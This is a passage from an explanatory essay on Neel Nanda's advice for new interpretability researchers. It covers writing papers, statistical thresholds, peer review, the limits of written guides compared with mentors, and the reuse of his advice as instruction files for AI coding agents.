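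*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) involved a similar mistake, which the researchers caught before publishing. They expected networks that do clock-style addition to use the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers. Early results agreed, but the networks often learned only one of the patterns that fitted the theorem, alongside several that didn't. The researchers investigated the mismatch and concluded that the networks were using an approximate version of the theorem.

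### From claims to a paper

Nanda builds a paper around one to three specific claims, because readers will rarely remember more. Each claim should be only as strong as its evidence. One trustworthy example is enough to show that something can happen, but showing that it generally happens takes tests in many settings. A researcher who claims that a method is the best for some task has to compare it with serious alternatives. Nanda has never seen a convincing guarantee in deep learning, and mentions this kind of claim only for completeness. By this standard, the universality paper could safely have claimed that its networks relied on particular representations. But its abstract says that networks "consistently learn this algorithm", a claim that needed evidence against other algorithms.

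Nanda usually tells the people he supervises to start writing a month before a conference deadline. Before that, they should recheck at least three-quarters of the experiments they plan to mention, and ideally all of them. The first draft is a handful of bullet points giving the claims, why they matter, and one to three key experiments for each. These become the abstract, which opens with an uncontroversial sentence about the subject, then gives the problem, the contribution, the main evidence and the implications. The researcher then outlines the introduction and the whole paper and makes rough figures before writing the full text.

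At each step, the researcher should get feedback, since a mentor can correct an outline far more quickly than eight dense pages. The researcher should also cut anything the paper doesn't need. Nanda also asks for a frank discussion of limitations, and thinks less of a paper when he spots a serious one that the authors haven't mentioned.

He recommends spending about the same amount of time on each of four parts of a paper: the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else. He reasons that readers spend about the same total time on each. For example, 1,000 people who read the abstract for half a minute spend 500 minutes in total, as do ten people who read the body for 50 minutes. He is "only half joking", and the rule can only sensibly apply to writing time. Checking the experiments has to come first, because readers can learn a wrong result from a clear abstract as easily as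 a right one.

### P-values and reviewers

Nanda is stricter about statistics than many journals. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and many fields accept anything below 0.05. He advises against that threshold, and in exploratory work he wants researchers to doubt any result that isn't below 0.001. If a researcher tests 100 false hypotheses, an average of five will pass at 0.05 by luck. At 0.001, an average of one will pass for every ten batches of 100.

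He supports this with an analysis of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and those between 0.005 and 0.05 only 28%. However, these figures come from psychology, and Nanda admits that machine learning researchers rarely use such tests. A stricter threshold also wouldn't have helped the universality paper, because more data would have produced the same results.

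Peer review didn't catch the problem either. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the universality paper in 2023 and Stander and colleagues' rebuttal in 2024. Nanda thinks peer review is a poor way to find the truth, and that reviewers favour work that seems novel and doesn't challenge their beliefs. He cites a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which two separate sets of reviewers assessed some of the same papers and often disagreed. That is good evidence that acceptance depends partly on luck, but it doesn't show which way reviewers are biased.

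He recognises that this matters less for him than for most of his readers, for whom one or two first-author papers at a top conference could make a real difference. He advises them to spend most of the project doing the best science they can, and to think about reviewers only towards the end, when they prepare the work for submission. If changes made to please reviewers weaken the paper, the authors can undo them in the version they post online. For a first project, he suggests choosing a question whose story will be obvious, such as whether a new method beats the best existing one on a standard measure.

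The standard format rewards claims that researchers can defend, so even well-presented papers tend to leave out what they learned by struggling with the project: which steps were fiddly, what they misunderstood for months, and what they suspect but can't prove. Nanda thinks this tacit knowledge is often among the most valuable results of a project, and suggests putting it in the first appendix or an accompanying blog post.

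## How the advice has been used, and what still needs a mentor

Readers have mostly thanked Nanda for his guides, but this is weak evidence that the advice worked, because people usually comment soon after reading, before they can know whether it has improved their research. Under his posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, newcomers describe them as timely and useful. One had taken up the subject after seeing one of Nanda's videos, was probably too busy with children to apply for mentoring, and planned to keep learning online.

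Some commenters questioned the advice. One agreed that beginners should avoid experiments that need a lot of computing power, but pointed out that AI companies value experience of training models on several processors at once, which beginners who follow this advice won't get. The same commenter asked why capable people keep making the mistakes Nanda describes, such as building on methods they don't understand. The question matters because people who overrate their understanding will assume the warning is for others.

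At least one reader has documented following the guide. Their public notes turn its first stage into a checklist, which opens with Nanda's warning not to just read things. But the first two tasks are to read a textbook chapter and a long paper, which the reader found too complicated. They then coded a small language model using Nanda's template. A mentor could have quickly told them to start with the code.

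There doesn't seem to be a study comparing people who read the guides with similar people who didn't. The best results come from people Nanda mentored in person. Of the 50 or so he had supervised by mid-2025, about seven were doing important work at leading AI companies, according to his interviewer at 80,000 Hours. Nanda had selected and supervised all of them, so their careers can't show how much his writing helps someone who only reads it.

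### Instructions for AI agents

AI agents now use some of the advice too. One commenter condensed the first process post into standing instructions for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They tested the instructions by asking Claude Sonnet 3.7 to repeat a published experiment with part of the training data removed, giving it only a short prompt and a link to the code. With the new instructions, the agent worked much more efficiently and completed the task, which it had failed to do with an older, simpler set.

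The commenter said they had not tested this systematically. They had also refined the instructions on the same task, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks. It is also unclear whether Nanda's advice caused the improvement. The commenter describes working on the instructions when Sonnet 3.7 first came out, about two months before Nanda published the post, so some of the improvement may have come before they added his principles.

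Other people have reused Nanda's advice on writing papers. The AI safety researcher Maksym Andriushchenko (GitHub handle max-andr) merged it with tips from three other researchers in *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide* (max-andr, 2026), a file that the coding agent Claude Code can load as instructions. The file keeps many of Nanda's standards, including his strict threshold for p-values and his advice to assume that the work contains a mistake and look for it. Another user copied the file to their own account within two hours.

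Merging advice from four people also creates conflicts. max-andr tells the agent to match its confidence to the evidence and lists hedged claims as a legitimate kind of claim, but elsewhere he says that hedge words "should almost always be dropped". An experienced writer would see that the second rule is about style and ignore it when a result is uncertain, while an agent might delete a "may" that was needed for accuracy.

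Hermes, an AI agent from Nous Research, comes with a similar set of instructions installed by default. Orchestra Research's *Research Paper Writing* credits Nanda with its central principle, that a paper should tell one short, rigorous story supported by evidence. It also gives his half-joking rule about dividing writing time equally among the parts of a paper as a serious instruction. It is unclear what equal time would mean for an agent that drafts an abstract in seconds.

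A more serious change is that Orchestra Research applies rules for writing papers to a whole project. One rule is "If an experiment doesn't map to a claim, don't run it." This is sensible for a nearly finished paper, but during exploration a researcher has no claim to test yet. The instructions do allow the agent to go back and design new experiments after an unexpected finding, but an agent that followed the rule strictly would still skip most of the exploration.

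skills.sh's *ml paper writing* (2026), a directory entry for a related set of instructions, lists 417 installs. That measures interest, and there seems to be no published test of whether any of these files improves an agent's research. Orchestra Research does give results for a different part of its instructions: agents that analysed why their code had failed before fixing it recovered from 62% of failures, compared with 43% otherwise. Someone could test Nanda's advice in the same way, by giving the same agent the same project with and without it. This would be much easier than a trial with people, but it wouldn't show how much the advice helps a human beginner.

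### What a mentor does

When Nanda started supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. In the guide he lists what a good mentor does, and the table below sorts those tasks by how well a text could do them.

| What the mentor does | What a text can offer instead |
|---|---|
| **Mostly replaceable** | |
| Suggests a first project | Starter projects and papers to extend |
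| Points out relevant papers, methods and standard comparisons | Reading lists and checklists, until they go out of date |
| **Partly replaceable** | |
| Helps choose the next experiment | General rules, which the learner has to apply |
| Notices skills the learner doesn't know they lack | A list of skills for the learner to rate themselves on |
| Helps present the work | A structure and common mistakes, but no news of what confused a reader |
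| Passes on research taste | Exercises, and answers to other people's questions |
| **Hardly replaceable** | |
| Criticises the learner's results | Questions for the learner to ask about their own work |
| Presses the learner to drop a failing project | Time limits that nobody enforces |
| Provides motivation and accountability | Encouragement |
| Vouches for the learner to employers | Nothing |

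A text can list the usual flaws in experiments, but it can't check a particular plot for them. Mentors miss things too. Nanda supervised the universality paper that misidentified its networks' algorithm, and he told 80,000 Hours that after two rounds of corrections he was still not entirely sure he believed the latest version. In the guide he says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. Still, a mentor's criticism reduces mistakes more than most beginners can on their own.

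Nanda considers pushing his MATS trainees to change direction one of the most valuable things he does for them. The guide sets time limits for the same purpose, but readers have to apply them to projects they have become attached to. People who can't decide where to start have a similar problem. The guide already told readers to stop preparing and begin, yet the recent graduate who asked about "Stage 0" had read it and was still deliberating. A few sentences written for that graduate seem to have worked better than the long guide.

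References are the clearest case of something that still needs a mentor. Nanda thinks people exaggerate so much in references that most are useless, and that employers can only rely on those from people they know. Readers can't get a reference like that from a guide. Their own published work can partly substitute for one, since a good paper is "kind of a portable credential", as Nanda told 80,000 Hours. But someone still has to read the paper, and a respected mentor can persuade them to.

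### Learning taste from someone else's answers

Research taste is the hardest item in the table to place, because Nanda thinks it has several parts and a text can teach some of them much better than others. He divides it into four:

- **Intuition** is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that a result is suspicious.
- **A conceptual framework** is the knowledge that lets a researcher explain such a feeling or overrule it. In interpretability, this includes how language models work and what each technique can show.
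- **A strategic picture** is a sense of which problems matter and what other people have already tried.
- **Conviction** is enough belief in a direction to keep going after setbacks.

As Nanda says, people can learn much of the conceptual framework and the strategic picture by reading. He thinks conviction is largely a matter of personality.

Intuition is harder to convey in writing. Nanda says a good experimental design feels clean to him, while with a bad one he feels a shifting unease and keeps thinking of other explanations. But readers can't check whether their own unease is the same feeling, and a beginner may feel uneasy about every experiment or about none.

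Nanda compares a learner developing intuition to a neural network in training, which improves by making predictions and finding out how wrong they were. Someone who learns only from their own projects gets very few such corrections. A mentor can supply labelled data, meaning examples with the answers attached.

Nanda suggests several exercises based on this idea. Before a meeting, the learner writes down their questions and predicts the mentor's answer to each. When the mentor's answer differs, the learner asks why, then repeats the reasoning in their own words until the mentor agrees they have understood it. The learner can also score a list of research ideas out of ten before seeing the mentor's scores. If the learner gives an idea 9 and the mentor gives it 3, they discuss what the learner missed.

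A learner who shows a mentor a list of 20 ideas can get 20 corrections in an afternoon. At four finished projects a year, getting as many from experience would take five years. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah acknowledges that this feedback is usually less accurate than the results of carrying out the idea, but argues that there can be orders of magnitude more of it. The learner is also copying one person's judgement, including its mistakes, and Nanda warns that many mentors don't have good taste.

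None of these exercises works without a mentor. A learner can predict what an expert would say about their idea, but they need the expert's answer to check the prediction.

Published papers can fill some of the gap. Nanda recommends reading a paper's introduction, predicting the methods and main results, and then reading on to compare. A learner could do this several times a week, and the answers come from many researchers instead of one. Although Nanda doesn't suggest these exercises in the guide, a learner could also write down their own opinion of a paper before reading his comments in the annotated list, or pause one of his videos of himself doing research and guess what he will try next.

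As Nanda points out, however, papers are a biased sample. Researchers mostly publish projects that worked, so a learner who predicted success every time would nearly always be right, and would learn nothing about recognising a bad idea. Papers also leave out most of the decisions that need taste, such as which experiments the researchers rejected, or when they almost gave up. And some papers are wrong. A reader who predicted the matrix algorithm in the universality paper would have marked a wrong answer correct.

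### Lasers and prizewinners

In "The TEA Set" (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how far written instructions can replace personal contact. He interviewed scientists who were trying to build their own TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, after a Canadian defence laboratory announced one in 1970. Several had tried using written sources alone, but he found nobody who had succeeded that way. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser, and even this was not always enough.

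In later work, Collins gives an example of what the written sources left out. One of the laser's electrical leads had to be short, but at first even the people who had built working lasers didn't know that its length mattered, so no author could have put it in a guide. Scientists who had seen a working laser copied its layout, including the short lead. Those who worked from a circuit diagram tended to use a longer one, and their lasers failed.

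This is good evidence that experts can leave out something essential without realising it, but weaker evidence about Nanda's guides. Collins studied a small number of laboratories, some of them rivals with reasons to be secretive, and their scientists were working from reports and papers not written to teach beginners. Interpretability experiments are also far easier to copy, since a learner can download the same model and run the same code. Collins's finding therefore probably applies less to running an experiment than to judging which one is worth running, because sharing code does not pass on the judgement that led researchers to write it.

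Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi studied mentoring on a much larger scale in "Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields" (2020), using records of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They compared scientists whose mentors later won scientific prizes with similar scientists whose mentors had comparable records but didn't win. Those with prizewinning mentors were two to four times as likely to win a prize themselves, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field.

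The researchers think future prizewinners pass on a skill at producing and communicating important work. That is plausible, but the study was not an experiment. Future prizewinners may have chosen more promising students in ways the records don't show, and after winning they can help former students with introductions and nominations. A more basic limitation is that everyone in the study had a mentor, so it can't show how people manage with only written advice.

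Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did best when they worked on their own topics and wrote a small fraction of their papers with the mentor. This fits Nanda's view of the exercises as a way to get started, and someone who still predicts their mentor's answers perfectly after ten years has probably been copying the mentor for too long.

### Who the advice suits

A mentor can also tell which advice a particular person needs. Nanda's guide warns against getting lost in one odd result and, soon after, against doing many things superficially. Both are real mistakes, but a learner who has spent three days on an anomaly could cite the guide for either stopping or continuing. Nanda knows that readers tend to follow the wrong one of two opposing warnings, and he told 80,000 Hours that he easily assumes other people think as he does. Describing both extremes is probably the best a writer can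 do, but someone who watched the learner for an hour would usually know which warning to give.

His own path may not transfer well either. Nanda thinks his career would have gone far worse if he had tried for a PhD. He admits that this biases him, and includes the best arguments he has heard for doing one, mainly the freedom to spend years on a question no company would fund. He concludes that the quality of the supervisor matters more than the choice between a university and a company. The research process he describes may also be specific to experimental work. One reader with a background in US–Soviet relations contrasted it with their own training, where a thesis adviser kept a note on his monitor that read "What is the argument?"

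A popular guide can also draw too many people into one field. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin says interpretability is probably too popular compared with other work on making AI safe, and names Nanda's guides among the reasons. Nanda largely agrees, and told 80,000 Hours that the field attracts a disproportionate share of newcomers. He said this is partly because the puzzles are so appealing and partly because the field has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted.

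Nanda still wants more good people in interpretability, because he thinks AI safety as a whole has far too few. He argues that people are less interchangeable than they seem, and that he would be much less effective in another area. But he advises anyone without a strong preference to choose a more neglected area, and encourages people to apply widely. One of his former trainees, Cody Rushing, now works on AI control at the research organisation Redwood Research. Nanda adds that interpretability lets people gain technical skills that are useful elsewhere, with few resources.

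This is a reasonable defence, and nobody has measured how many people the guides brought in. But Nanda also says the supply of mentors limits how fast a field can grow. A guide makes it easier to become a promising beginner but doesn't directly create mentors, so a successful guide leaves more people competing for places like the eight in his own MATS stream.

### Finding a mentor

Because of the shortage, Nanda advises readers to email less famous researchers, such as a paper's first author, who have more time. Collins's study suggests another reason to choose first authors. He found that scientists couldn't learn to build the laser from a go-between who had never built one. A first author has run the experiments recently and is more likely to remember which steps were fiddly, while a senior author may, like Nanda, not have read the code.

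Nanda suggests asking for something small in the first email, such as a conversation about the recipient's paper or feedback on a few project ideas, which can grow into regular mentoring if it goes well. He advises writers to put the most impressive facts about themselves in the first sentence or two, keep the message short and link to a longer document for details. Good questions help, but language models have made it easy to sound familiar with someone's work, so Nanda thinks a link to research that builds on it is more convincing.

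Learners who can't find a mentor can usually find collaborators through online groups, universities or local AI safety organisations. Although another beginner can't provide expert judgement or a valuable reference, they can ask why a project is still going after two days without progress, and they will notice if next week's results don't arrive.
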